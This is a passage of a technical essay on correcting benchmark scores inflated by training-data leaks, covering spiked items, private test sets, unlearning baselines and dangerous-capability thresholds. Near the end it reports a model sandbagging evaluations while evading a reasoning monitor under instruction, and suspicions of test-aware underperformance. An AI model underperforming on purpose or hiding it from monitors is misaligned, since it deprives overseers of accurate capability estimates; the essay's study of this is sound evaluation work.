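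An evaluator usually doesn't know which case applies. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, since specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer people copy them. *Excess Separability* (2026) also considers this plausible, because easy items tend to be shorter and more formulaic. If so, many real leaks will resemble the easy case, where every correction in the table made the score worse. But leaks can also be more common among hard items. A difficult competition problem may attract more published solutions than an easy one, and a developer who deliberately trains on test items gains most from those the model gets wrong.

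*Excess Separability* proposes a partial remedy for this problem. The evaluator gives every item to a panel of models that could not have seen the benchmark, and measures each item's difficulty by the share of models that answer it correctly. The evaluator then compares items that look memorized with items of the same difficulty that do not. The panel must be strong enough to answer some of the hard items, but models that predate the benchmark may fail them all.

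### How many items to insert

In Wei and colleagues' test with a heavy random leak, 10 spiked items were enough to calibrate the memorization predictor for IPW. So few suffice because Platt scaling fits only two numbers, and heavily repeated items have such different detector scores from clean ones that a few of each can place the curve. The researchers also balanced the calibration items across copy counts.

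The correctness predictor needed several hundred items before imputation did as well as IPW, although it also has only two parameters. The relation between one model's confidence and another model's answers is much weaker, so each item provides less information.

Choosing the threshold without any spiked items is less reliable. Wei and colleagues tested an existing rule that drops the items whose removal lowers the score most clearly. The rule usually marked about 60% of the items as leaked, twice the true share. On HellaSwag items that had leaked once, it increased the typical error from 0.9 points to 10.0.

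A developer can't spike a benchmark published after the model was trained, but a predictor calibrated on other text may still work. With Min-K%, IPW calibrated on inserted Wikipedia passages reduced the error on the heavy MMLU leak from 13.1 points to 5.5, compared with 4.7 after calibration on MMLU itself. For lighter leaks, calibrating on Wikipedia slightly increased the error. With Min-K%++, calibrating on Wikipedia did not correct the scores.

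All these results concern exact copies. A reworded or translated item may not have an unusual probability, so the predictor could treat it as clean and keep the recalled answer. The models are also small by current standards and have not been through the reinforcement learning that can hide the traces of a leak. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that no detector it tested could reliably tell which parts of a benchmark OLMo 2 had trained on. A developer could recalibrate the predictor after reinforcement learning, but if the signal had faded, the predictor would give leaked and clean items similar probabilities, and most of the inflation would remain.

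The simulation also leaves out any error from the leak's effect on items the model never saw, because Wei and colleagues used the clean twin's answers for those items. They did this to exclude ordinary differences between two training runs.

For spiking to work, the developer has to plan it before training and show evaluators which items were inserted. It seems to do little harm to the model, since Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the contaminated Hubble models. At least some developers would probably be willing, since the developers of Apertus, an open model, inserted marker texts to study memorization.

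### Fresh items from the same distribution

The simplest alternative is to test the model on new questions of the same kind that it could not have seen. A developer who has several hundred clean items for a correctness predictor could score the model on those directly. With 500 items, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, similar to the combined estimator's best results. The estimate also would not depend on whether the leaked items were easy or hard.

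A well-known example is GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

A more recent example is *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests whether models can use software tools to complete tasks. Its developers published 500 tasks and kept another 500 private. Across the 20 models they tested, the public score minus the private score ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points. OpenAI's models had the largest average gap, 8.4 points, compared with 4.8 for Anthropic's. The developers treat the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination. All but one of the models did better on the public tasks, so those tasks may be easier. That would not explain why the gap differs between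 companies, but the developers note that they tested only a few models from each company.

*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, found a gap in the other direction, with 28 models scoring an average of 3.8 points lower on the 30 public items than on the 112 private ones. A leak should raise the public score, so the public items were probably harder. If they had also leaked, their difficulty could have hidden several points of inflation. Even random assignment might not prevent this, because with only 30 items in one group, the two groups can differ greatly in difficulty by chance.

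Rewording old items takes less work than writing new ones, but it leaves much of the recall in place, as in the earlier tests of rewriting. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four models on 100 GSM8K items each and repeated the training with four random seeds. This deliberate leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on rewordings that kept the numbers and the answer. Comparing accuracy on the two versions would therefore have revealed only 6 of those 25 points. Fresh items for a mathematics benchmark need to be new problems with different answers.

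Opoku and Banahene state how uncertain their result is, and they include the effect of rewording alone on a model's score, which they measured with a private set of items they wrote. Their audit of five open models on two benchmarks found no advantage on the original wording that pointed to exposure. The advantage could be at most about 5 points for four of the ten model-benchmark pairs, but the upper limit was higher for the others, up to 21 points.

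### Correction compared with unlearning

The table compares these approaches with UBD, the unlearning method that trains the model toward estimated clean probabilities. UBD's error is calculated from its published accuracies, assuming that 30% of the items leaked, as in the Hubble simulation. The figures come from different models and benchmarks, so the comparison is rough.

| | UBD unlearning | Correction with spiked items | Fresh items |
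|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights of five versions of the model | Training data before training, token probabilities afterward | Answers only |
| Main cost | Training the five versions | A second model, and several hundred clean items for the best estimators | Writing new items and keeping them private |
| Error in the total score | 1.8 to 3.6 points too low | 1.8 points for a heavy random leak on MMLU | Standard error of about 2.2 points for 500 items |
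| Known failure | Lowers accuracy on items that never leaked | Error of 10 points or more when the leaked items are unusually easy or hard | New items may be easier or harder than the old ones |

Statistical correction can't damage the model's abilities, because it doesn't change the model. It can still lower the score too much, as it did when easy items leaked. Its errors are also easier to trace than those of unlearning, because an evaluator can check each predictor separately on the held-back items and see how much the score depends on each one. But the evaluator can't learn much from this check about a leak that favors easy or hard items, because the developer chose the spiked items at random.

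A developer who planned ahead would usually get a more dependable score from correction than from unlearning, and an even better one from a large private test set. Unlearning is more useful when the evaluator needs a working model, for instance to watch it carry out a long task that can't be scored from a list of predicted answers. It also doesn't require the developer to have inserted anything before training, although spiked items would let the evaluator check whether the unlearning had worked.

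## Testing whether an unlearned baseline can be trusted

An evaluator needs an unlearned baseline only when there is no retrained reference to check it against, so the unlearning method has to be tested on items where the right outcome is known in some other way. After unlearning, the model's score shouldn't change on items it can't have seen. On items that the developer planted in the training data, the score should fall to the level of their held-out twins, which are items from the same benchmark that the developer randomly left out. The table lists five tests in the order an evaluator would run them.

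| Test | Correct result | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Treat items known to be unseen | Accuracy stays the same | The method removes ability, so the baseline is too low |
| Unlearn planted items | They score the same as their held-out twins, however often they appeared | Recall remains if they score higher, and ability is lost if they score lower |
| Compare individual answers with a clean model's | The two models agree about as often as two clean models do | Errors in opposite directions are canceling in the total |
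| Repeat with several random seeds | The baselines are close together | One run's score depends heavily on chance |
| Train the unlearned model briefly on other data | Planted items gain no more than their held-out twins | The method suppressed the recall and did not remove it |

### Checking the setup

Before running these tests, the evaluator should confirm that the model memorized the planted items and that the scoring works. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures and found several faults that would have spoiled the results without causing an error message. One of their benchmarks, MMBench, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each question with the options in different orders. A random split would have put about half the questions that the model was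 supposed to forget in the retain set as well.

Another fault was a scoring rule that accepted any answer containing the correct letter. When the prompt left out the list of options, a model that had never trained on the questions scored 87% by this rule. It scored 84% when the researchers counted a wrong letter as correct, so the rule barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A programming error also applied the training loss to the whole prompt instead of only the answer. This eliminated the memorization that the experiment needed, although the training run finished normally.

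If the model never memorized the planted items, unlearning them can reveal damage but can't show whether the method removes recall. Khan and colleagues therefore went ahead with the test only if the contaminated model scored at least 15 points higher on those items than a retrained reference, which is roughly three standard errors with 100 items.

### Items the model never saw

The safest unseen items are new ones, written to the benchmark's specification after training ended. Suppose an evaluator has 500 of them, and unlearning turns 45 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 5 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the method has almost certainly removed some ability. UBD, which lowered the models' scores on unseen items by 7 to 9 points, would fail this test.

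Showing that a method does no harm takes more items. If unlearning changed the same share of answers but the gains and losses balanced, the evaluator would need about 1,250 items to rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

The unseen items also have to resemble the benchmark. Unlearning does the most damage to material close to the forget set, so checking only general knowledge would underestimate the damage to questions like those in the benchmark. *PreUnlearn* (2026) measured this damage with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity was 5.2 times its original value on the material closest to the forget set, 3.8 times at a middle distance and 2.4 times on the most distant material. NPO did much less damage, raising perplexity on the closest material by at most 65%.

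In 2024, the standard tests of unlearning could overstate how well a method worked. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu et al., 2024) surveyed 72 papers on unlearning from that year. In 82% of them, researchers tested their methods on one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should keep, and the two sets usually had little to do with each other. When Thaker and colleagues made small, harmless changes that linked the two sets, some supposedly forgotten information reappeared, and some models had lost much more useful knowledge than the original tests showed.

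### Planted items

The developer plants items at several rates to test whether a method removes the right amount. The next table shows invented results for two methods. Without the leak, the model would have answered 50% of each group correctly, so a perfect method would give 50% in every row.

| Copies in training | Before unlearning | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (held-out twins) | 50% | 40% | 50% |
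| 1 | 52% | 42% | 49% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 46% |
| 16 | 76% | 66% | 38% |
| 64 | 94% | 84% | 29% |

Method A lowers accuracy by 10 points in every group, regardless of how much the model memorized. Accuracy still rises with the number of copies, so recall remains, and the drop on the held-out twins shows that the model has also lost ability. Method B does not change accuracy on the held-out twins but pushes accuracy on the heavily memorized items far below 50%. A developer who had planted every item four times and looked only at those items would have preferred Method A.

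The evaluator can also use planted items to choose how strong the unlearning should be, but should then tune the method on half of them and judge it on the other half. Otherwise the chosen setting may suit only those items. Thaker and colleagues found a similar problem in published work, where some methods did well on a benchmark because they fitted its test questions.

The results apply only to leaks that resemble the planted ones. Results from exact copies planted during fine-tuning are weak evidence about forum solutions in the pretraining data.

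### Hubble's unlearning test

Wei and colleagues ran a test of this kind on pretraining data, using book passages and invented biographies. They took texts that appeared 256 times in the training data of the largest contaminated Hubble model, applied unlearning to half of them, and checked whether this also affected the other half. A third group of texts had never been in the training data. For the passages, they measured the probability the model assigned to the text. For the biographies, they tested whether it could pick out a missing personal detail. Ideally, the unlearned model would match the clean model on the unlearned half and the contaminated model on everything else.

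They tried three methods: RMU, a related method called representation rerouting, and SatImp, which gives some tokens more weight than others in the unlearning loss. None reached the target at any setting they tried. Each made the contaminated model more like the clean one on the texts it was meant to forget, but also harmed its performance on the texts it was meant to keep and on a separate test set. SatImp came closest. The researchers had used Wikipedia text as the retain set. When they instead used the half to be kept, which resembled the forget set much more closely, the pattern was similar, and RMU and representation rerouting did worse.

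The result is a bad sign even for an evaluator who wants to remove a whole benchmark and might not mind losing the other half of the memorized texts. The methods affected material outside the forget set, so they might also affect questions that the model could answer without the leak.

The experiment could not measure that effect directly, because a clean model can work out the answers to many benchmark questions but has little basis for inferring where an invented person went to university. Hubble's training data also contained test items from MMLU and other benchmarks, but Wei and colleagues did not unlearn these, and no later study appears to have done so.

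### Unlearning real benchmark questions

The closest experiment is Khan and colleagues' study of MMBench and ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 questions from each benchmark and trained reference models without 100 of those questions. In the five combinations of model and benchmark that passed their checks, the contaminated models answered 95% to 100% of the 100 correctly. The reference models answered 77% to 82% correctly, because they could work out most of the answers from what they had learned elsewhere. An accurate unlearning method would therefore have lowered the score by only about 20 points.

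The researchers applied six unlearning methods at three learning rates, giving 234 unlearned models. At the lowest rate, most methods hardly changed the score. At the highest rate, five of the six pushed it far below the reference and reduced accuracy on the questions the model was not meant to unlearn. The best method depended on the learning rate, so comparing the methods at a single rate could easily have led to the wrong choice.

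In 64 of the 234 models, accuracy on the retained questions fell below 70%. Khan and colleagues compared the other 170 with the untreated contaminated model, summing the errors on the forgotten and retained questions. Unlearning brought 132 of them closer to the reference, while the other 38 were just as far from it or farther.

These models learned the questions by fine-tuning, which probably makes the leak easier to remove than one from pretraining. Each reference also came from a single training run.

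### Forget quality and other measures of closeness

Many researchers measure closeness to a retrained model with a statistic called forget quality, from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*. Their benchmark contains 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and the model has to forget some of the authors. For each question, they compute

*truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(reworded right answer)^(1/length)*

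where length is the number of tokens in the answer and the average covers several wrong answers. A low ratio means that the model still prefers the truth. The evaluator then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap *G* between their two cumulative distributions. For *n* questions, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates the resulting p-value as

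*p ≈ 2 exp(−nG²)*

Researchers often report the base-10 logarithm of *p* as forget quality, so a value near zero suggests a close match. The value also depends on the size of the forget set. A gap of 0.2 gives a forget quality of −0.4 (*p* = 0.40) with 40 questions, which looks excellent, but −6.6 with 400 questions, which looks terrible.

The test also doesn't account for which question produced which ratio, so two models with the same set of ratios could get a perfect result even if those ratios came from different questions.

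Forget quality also depends on which reference answers are used to compute it. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a model forget 1% of the TOFU data. Forget quality computed with reworded answers improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model could still repeat the original answers word for word. When they used those original answers instead, forget quality was −31.05. Their alternative, FADE, has the unlearned and retrained models generate answers and compares the probabilities that each assigns to the other's answers. By this measure, many unlearning methods left the model farther from the retrained one than it was before unlearning.

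Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested 12 of these measures on models whose training history they knew. They counted a measure as faithful if it could separate 30 models that had learned the TOFU facts from 30 that hadn't. The truth ratio was the most faithful, with an AUC of 0.95. They counted a measure as robust if its results held up under further training and compression of the weights. The truth ratio did much worse on this test. The best measure overall was extraction strength, which reflects how little of a text the model needs to see before it can reproduce the rest. In a similar comparison of 13 measures for models that handle images and text, *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was the most faithful but not among the most robust.

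### Comparing one item at a time

For multiple-choice benchmarks, KL divergence gives a more direct comparison. If *p* is the clean model's probability for an option and *q* is the unlearned model's, the divergence on one item is

*KL = Σ p × ln(p / q), summed over the options*

The table applies this to three possible unlearned models and the question about the falling stone.

| Option | Clean model | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
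|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 meters | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 30 meters | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 45 meters (right) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 90 meters | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| *KL from the clean model* | | *0.02* | *0.56* | *0.25* |

Models 1 and 2 both get the item right, but Model 2 has kept most of its recall. Model 3 gets it wrong, although its probabilities are closer to the clean model's than Model 2's are. An evaluator needs to measure both the score and the divergence from the clean model, because neither one being right guarantees the other.

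Sun and colleagues found the same disagreement between score and divergence on the multiple-choice MATH questions as on MMLU-Pro. Rewording the questions and shuffling the options brought the contaminated Qwen model's score closer to the clean model's than UBD unlearning did, but the average divergence was higher, at 1.21 compared with 0.49 for UBD.

This comparison requires a clean model, because held-out twins can show what a planted group's average score should be, but not which of its items the model should get right. An evaluator without a clean version of the model under test would have to make the comparison on a smaller pair of models, such as Hubble's, and assume the method behaves similarly on the larger model.

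### Repeating the test

Wei and colleagues noted that even the paired Hubble models sometimes disagree on items neither has seen. An unlearned model therefore can't be expected to match one reference perfectly. Cho and colleagues allow for this by reporting how much FADE would vary from the randomness of training alone. An evaluator could do the same for individual answers by measuring how often two references agree. If they agree on 90% of items, an unlearned model that agrees with one of them on 88% is doing well, while 75% would suggest a real difference.

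The unlearning itself also needs repeating. Suppose the correct score is 49%, and five runs with different seeds give 41%, 46%, 48%, 52% and 58%. Their average is correct, but the standard deviation is 6.4 points, so a single run could easily be several points off. Repeating only the unlearning step would still miss variation from training the original model. Khan and colleagues used three unlearning seeds for two of their models, but only one training seed for every contaminated model and reference.

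### Whether the answers come back

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that deleting a training record and suppressing an answer can have different results. A model may stop giving an answer while its weights still contain most of the information needed to produce it. One sign of this is that the answer returns after brief training on something else. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content when researchers fine-tune them on harmless data. Ideally, a model retrained without that content would not recover it.

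Further training can also improve a model's ability, so the evaluator has to compare planted items with their held-out twins. Suppose both groups score 50% after unlearning, and brief training on ordinary text without the benchmark then raises the planted items to 68% and the held-out twins to 53%. The planted items gained 15 points more than the twins, and that difference is recall the method had suppressed. If the held-out twins had instead fallen from 50% to 40% during unlearning and then recovered to 49%, the method would have suppressed ability, and the baseline would have been too low.

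Other evidence suggests that unlearning often hides information. Dorna and colleagues retrained about 400 unlearned models on the material they had been made to unlearn, and many learned it faster than a model that had never seen it. They also cite work in which rewording the questions raised an unlearned model's score as much as tenfold.

In a small experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two differently worded answers to each of 40 requests, then made it unlearn one wording. Only that wording became less likely in four of the six training orders they tried, while both wordings became less likely in the other two.

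Khan and colleagues' results depended on how the model had learned the questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models had mostly memorized each question with its options in a fixed order, and there was no sign of hidden knowledge. The researchers then trained one model with the options in several orders, so that it learned the content of the answers. Of the ScienceQA questions that the unlearned versions got wrong in the original order, they answered 25% correctly in every other order tested, compared with 6% for the retrained model. The effect didn't generalize to MMBench, where the figures were 9% and 7%.

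### Why the order of training matters

A method that passes these tests on one model may fail on another that learned the same data in a different order. Yu and colleagues proved an impossibility result that shows why this can happen with gradient ascent.

Take a model with a single weight *w*, and suppose it has to forget an example on which its squared error is *w²*. With a step size of 0.05, gradient ascent multiplies *w* by 1.1 at each step. If two copies start with weights of 1.0 and 1.1, they are 0.1 apart at first, 0.26 apart after 10 steps and 1.08 apart after 25. In the researchers' linear models, which have many weights, the difference between the two copies grows in the same way in the directions that the forget set affects:

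*difference after t steps = (1 + growth rate)^t × difference at the start*

The copies start out different because each training stage begins from the weights left by the previous one. When a model has more weights than it needs, many combinations of weights fit the data equally well, and the order of the stages affects which combination training reaches. If the two copies' predictions end up 10 points apart, at least one must be 5 or more points from the retrained model used as the reference for both.

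In the researchers' experiments with language models, some copies that gave almost identical predictions before unlearning diverged within a few steps.

The theorem covers gradient ascent on linear models, and the experiments add NPO and SimNPO. Yu and colleagues conclude that, after staged training, a method can have at most two of three properties: it uses only the forget set, it works without knowing the training history, and it matches the retrained model. They exclude methods that use a retain set (such as RMU), change the original training to make later unlearning easier, or have formal guarantees based on stronger assumptions.

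The theorem doesn't show what happens when a method trains the model toward a target, as UBD does. In the example with one weight, ordinary training toward a fixed target would multiply the difference between the copies by 0.9 at each step, bringing them closer together. But UBD calculates its targets from the contaminated models, so a different training order could give different targets.

### Whether the right score is enough

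One reply to these results is that a baseline only needs the right score. The unlearned model doesn't have to be equivalent to a retrained one, since even two retrained models can have different weights and similar scores.

Khan and colleagues' results partly support this. Of the 170 models without severe damage, 132 moved closer to the reference in accuracy, but 159 moved farther from it in their internal activations. The typical model was 13% to 31% farther away than the untreated one, depending on the setting. Unlearning can therefore bring a model's accuracy closer to the reference's without making its activations more similar.

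However, the order of training also affects scores. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, all copies of Qwen2.5-14B went through the same NPO unlearning, which was unrelated to mathematics. One copy's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3.5 points, while another's fell by 23.5. Even an evaluator who only wants the score would therefore need to know the order in which their copy was trained.

A baseline's overall score may also be correct only for a particular mix of items, as it was when UBD's errors canceled on MMLU-Pro. The baseline could still be wrong for individual subjects in the benchmark.

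An unlearned model can match a retrained model on one measure and differ from it on another. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison, SimNPO had almost the same memorization score as the retrained model (0.32 against 0.31). But it scored 0.63 against the retrained model's 1.00 on privacy, which was based on whether detectors could still recognize the forgotten data. Khan and colleagues found that the models that had forgotten more tended to agree less with the reference on new questions.

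The reply is therefore reasonable if the evaluator has checked the score on unseen items and on planted items that vary in difficulty and number of copies. Even then, the check covers only the model and question format tested. Anyone who fine-tunes the unlearned model before a dangerous-capability evaluation would have to compare the planted and held-out items again after the fine-tuning.

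## Using the baseline in dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Developers compare the results with thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. One way to reach Critical is to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. A score below a threshold helps a developer rule out the risk and release the model with lighter safeguards.

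A leak normally raises a score. If the raw score is already below the threshold, the developer has little reason to correct it, because the counterfactual score is probably lower still. The baseline matters only when the raw score is above the threshold and the corrected score might be below it. A developer who relies on an unlearned baseline in that case is arguing for fewer precautions than would be required based on the raw score.

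### Why an underestimate costs more

A baseline that is too low can lead a developer to release a hazardous model with weak safeguards. If the developer publishes the weights, the mistake is permanent. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can withdraw every copy of a model once people can download it.

A baseline that is too high causes a false alarm, and the developer restricts a model that didn't need it. OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how disruptive such restrictions can be. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. OpenAI then delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model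 for advanced cyber work, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Astra did turn out to meet the threshold, but a false alarm would have caused the same delays and disruption. It could also make some software less safe, because defenders would have to wait for a tool that finds flaws. Still, a developer can lift a restriction after further testing.

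A simple decision rule captures the asymmetry. Let *p* be the probability that the counterfactual score is at or above the threshold, *M* the cost of missing a real hazard, and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Ruling out the risk has the lower expected cost only if

*p < A / (A + M)*

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, *p* has to be below 1/21, or about 5%.

### A baseline of 45 against a threshold of 50

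Suppose a model scores 58 on a test with a threshold of 50. The developer suspects a leak, unlearns the benchmark and gets a baseline of 45. When the developer checked the method on items where the model's score without exposure was known, its errors were as large as 9 points in either direction. The model's score without exposure to the benchmark could therefore be anywhere from 36 to 54. Since 54 is above the threshold, the developer hasn't ruled out the risk. With errors this large, the developer could rule it out only if the baseline were below 41.

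The result is the same if 9 points is a 95% range rather than a firm limit. With normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the chance that the counterfactual score is 50 or more is about 13%, well above the 5% that the decision rule allows. The baseline would have to be about 42 to satisfy the rule. If the test has 200 items and the 4.5 points don't already include sampling error, the 13% rises to about 19%.

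Only underestimates matter for this decision. If the method had sometimes been 9 points too high but never more than 2 points too low, the counterfactual score could be at most 47, and the developer could rule out the risk on this test. But in the published results for UBD, the method that estimates clean probabilities from five versions of a model, the baseline would have been about 7 points too low if a tenth of MMLU-Pro had leaked. An error of that size here would put the counterfactual score at 52.

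### When recall is the hazard

For most benchmarks, recalled answers are useless outside the test. A model that has memorized the answer to a question about a falling stone is no better at physics. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, however, an attacker may be able to use the recalled answer, in which case some of the score inflation is real capability.

ExploitBench, one of Astra's cyber tests, contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measures how far a model gets in turning each one into a working attack. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then recalled a different published vulnerability and used it to run its own code on the target. OpenAI gives this as an example of how exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have inflated Astra's score of 100%. "Inflated" is a fair description if the test is used to estimate a model's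 ability to develop new attacks. But many computers run software without the latest updates, and an attacker targeting one of them would benefit from the same recall.

Such recall should arguably be discounted when the memorized fact is easy to find online. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model with a search tool probably adds little to what a person could do with the same tool, and the same could be true of a model that has memorized the fact. This argument is weaker when the hard part is knowing which fact to look for. Astra chose the other vulnerability without a hint, which a novice with a search engine might not have managed.

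Whether a forgotten baseline makes sense depends on what the test measures.

| What the test measures | What a leaked item gives the model | Score to use |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of hazardous facts | The fact, or only the letter of the right option | The raw score, unless the model can't give the fact in an open answer |
| Practical skill, through questions that stand in for it | The answer to that question | The counterfactual score, if the method has passed its checks |
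| Exploitation of known vulnerabilities | A method that works on systems without the update | Both scores, since each describes a different threat |
| Attacks on new, private targets | Very little | The raw score |

Unlearning is best suited to the second row. TroubleshootingBench, another of Astra's tests, has 156 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. If its answers leaked, a model could recall them all and still be unable to help someone whose experiment had failed for a different reason. A test of hazardous facts needs a different check, in which the evaluator rewords the question and removes the answer options. A model that recalls only "option C" will fail, while one that knows the fact will usually answer correctly.

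### Forgetting the questions without forgetting the field

Even for a test of skill, unlearning the questions may remove the hazardous knowledge behind them. Unlearning does the most damage to material close to the forget set, which for a virology test is other virology. The clean-item loss is then a loss of the ability the evaluator wants to measure.

O'Brien and colleagues come closest to providing a retrained reference in a hazardous domain. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without biothreat-related text. They identified this text with keywords from 24,453 scientific documents associated with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the keywords, which removed 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of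 the data for a final training stage. In the final stage, a weaker version sent the flagged documents to a classifier first and dropped only 4.96%. The filtered models trained on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one and did about as well on unrelated tests.

The researchers compared filtering with Circuit Breaking, which suppresses knowledge after training. Circuit Breaking trains small sets of added weights to leave the model's activations unchanged on harmless text and to turn them in an unrelated direction on hazardous text. The suppressed model scored slightly lower than the filtered model on multiple-choice questions, but slightly higher when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers, computing each without showing the model the other options. If the filtered model is the right reference, an evaluator who uses Circuit Breaking to estimate the baseline could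 therefore underestimate it with the first format and overestimate it with the second.

The difference was much larger when the answer was in the prompt. The researchers generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. Filtered models did well when given the abstract, but those that had also undergone Circuit Breaking often still failed. A model that has never learned a fact can still use it after looking it up, so a suppressed copy would be a poor guide to what the original could do with a search tool.

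WMDP-Bio also shows that a baseline can be lower than a lack of knowledge alone would explain. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. In the early experiment with RMU, Zephyr-7B scored only 29.3% after unlearning. The questions may have changed a little since then, but a model that knew no biology and always chose the longest answer would still have scored far higher. The unlearned model had probably lost some of its test-taking ability along with its knowledge. To reduce the problem, O'Brien and colleagues excluded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

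These models can't serve directly as the reference for a leaked benchmark. The filter removed a whole subject, so the filtered model's score estimates what a model would know without biothreat text, not what it would score without having seen WMDP-Bio. A developer who used the filtered score as the counterfactual would subtract the hazardous knowledge the test is meant to measure. The models do allow a useful test of unlearning methods, which O'Brien and colleagues suggested but did not carry out.

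### The tested copy and the released model

Unlearning produces a modified copy of the model, but the developer will usually release the original. In the threshold example, the baseline of 45 is the copy's score, while the public would get the original, which scored 58. This doesn't matter if the 13-point difference is only useless recall. But if unlearning also removed hazardous knowledge from the copy, the released model still has that knowledge and the evaluation has not measured it.

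The developer could release the unlearned copy instead, but only if the knowledge stays gone. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The knowledge that Circuit Breaking had suppressed quickly returned, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Anyone with the weights could restore the knowledge in the same way without hazardous data, or even by accident. The filtered models also resisted training on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text better than the suppressed ones in almost every test.

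The version of a model that an evaluator tests can also affect the result through its safeguards. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested several versions of one model before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the versions shared an underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. One early version, which lacked the separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse, rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request. An unlearned copy is one more version to track, and its score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows which safeguards were active.

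### Refusals and garbled answers

An evaluator who scores refusals as wrong answers will mistake unwillingness for inability. The table shows Astra's results on the four tests that OpenAI uses for the High threshold in biology. The adjusted score counts every refusal as a success, so it is a cautious upper estimate.

| Test | Threshold | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
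| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Whether Astra passes the threshold on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. The test has 60 questions, so the raw score corresponds to 38 correct answers and the adjusted score to 54. SecureBio excluded refused questions when it reported its own results for the earlier Astra model. The same method would give 38 out of 44 here, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

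Unlearning can itself cause refusals, as it did in the model trained to give every option the same probability. Counting those refusals as wrong makes the baseline too low, but counting them all as correct makes it too high, because a clean model would have got some of the questions wrong. The evaluator can avoid much of the problem by starting from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and comparing refusal rates before and after unlearning.

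Some unlearning methods produce garbled answers, which are harder to deal with. An automatic grader will mark a broken sentence or a missing option letter as wrong, like a real mistake, and a refusal detector may miss it. The evaluator needs to count invalid answers separately and read a sample of them. If 4% of answers are invalid before unlearning and 20% afterward, much of the drop in score may have nothing to do with forgetting.

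### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a test may also fail on purpose (sandbagging), which lowers its score just as successful unlearning would. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected by the system that monitors its reasoning. Researchers had instructed it to evade the monitor, so the result doesn't show that Astra hides sandbagging unprompted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries about sandbagging in the newer model's biology tests, where some scores fell slightly. The suspicion is based on signs that the model often knows when it is being tested, and there is no direct evidence that it held back.

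Unlearning could make the problem worse. Methods such as NPO train a model to assign lower probability to right answers on recognizable hazard questions. The model could learn to fail whenever the topic comes up while still retaining the knowledge in its weights.

Testing the copy on fresh questions from the same field can help detect sandbagging, which would usually lower its score on them, just as damage would. The test would not catch a model that failed only on the items it had been trained to forget, or one that was already sandbagging before unlearning. To catch the second kind, the evaluator would have to look for skills the model shows in ordinary work but not in tests.

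### Long agent tasks

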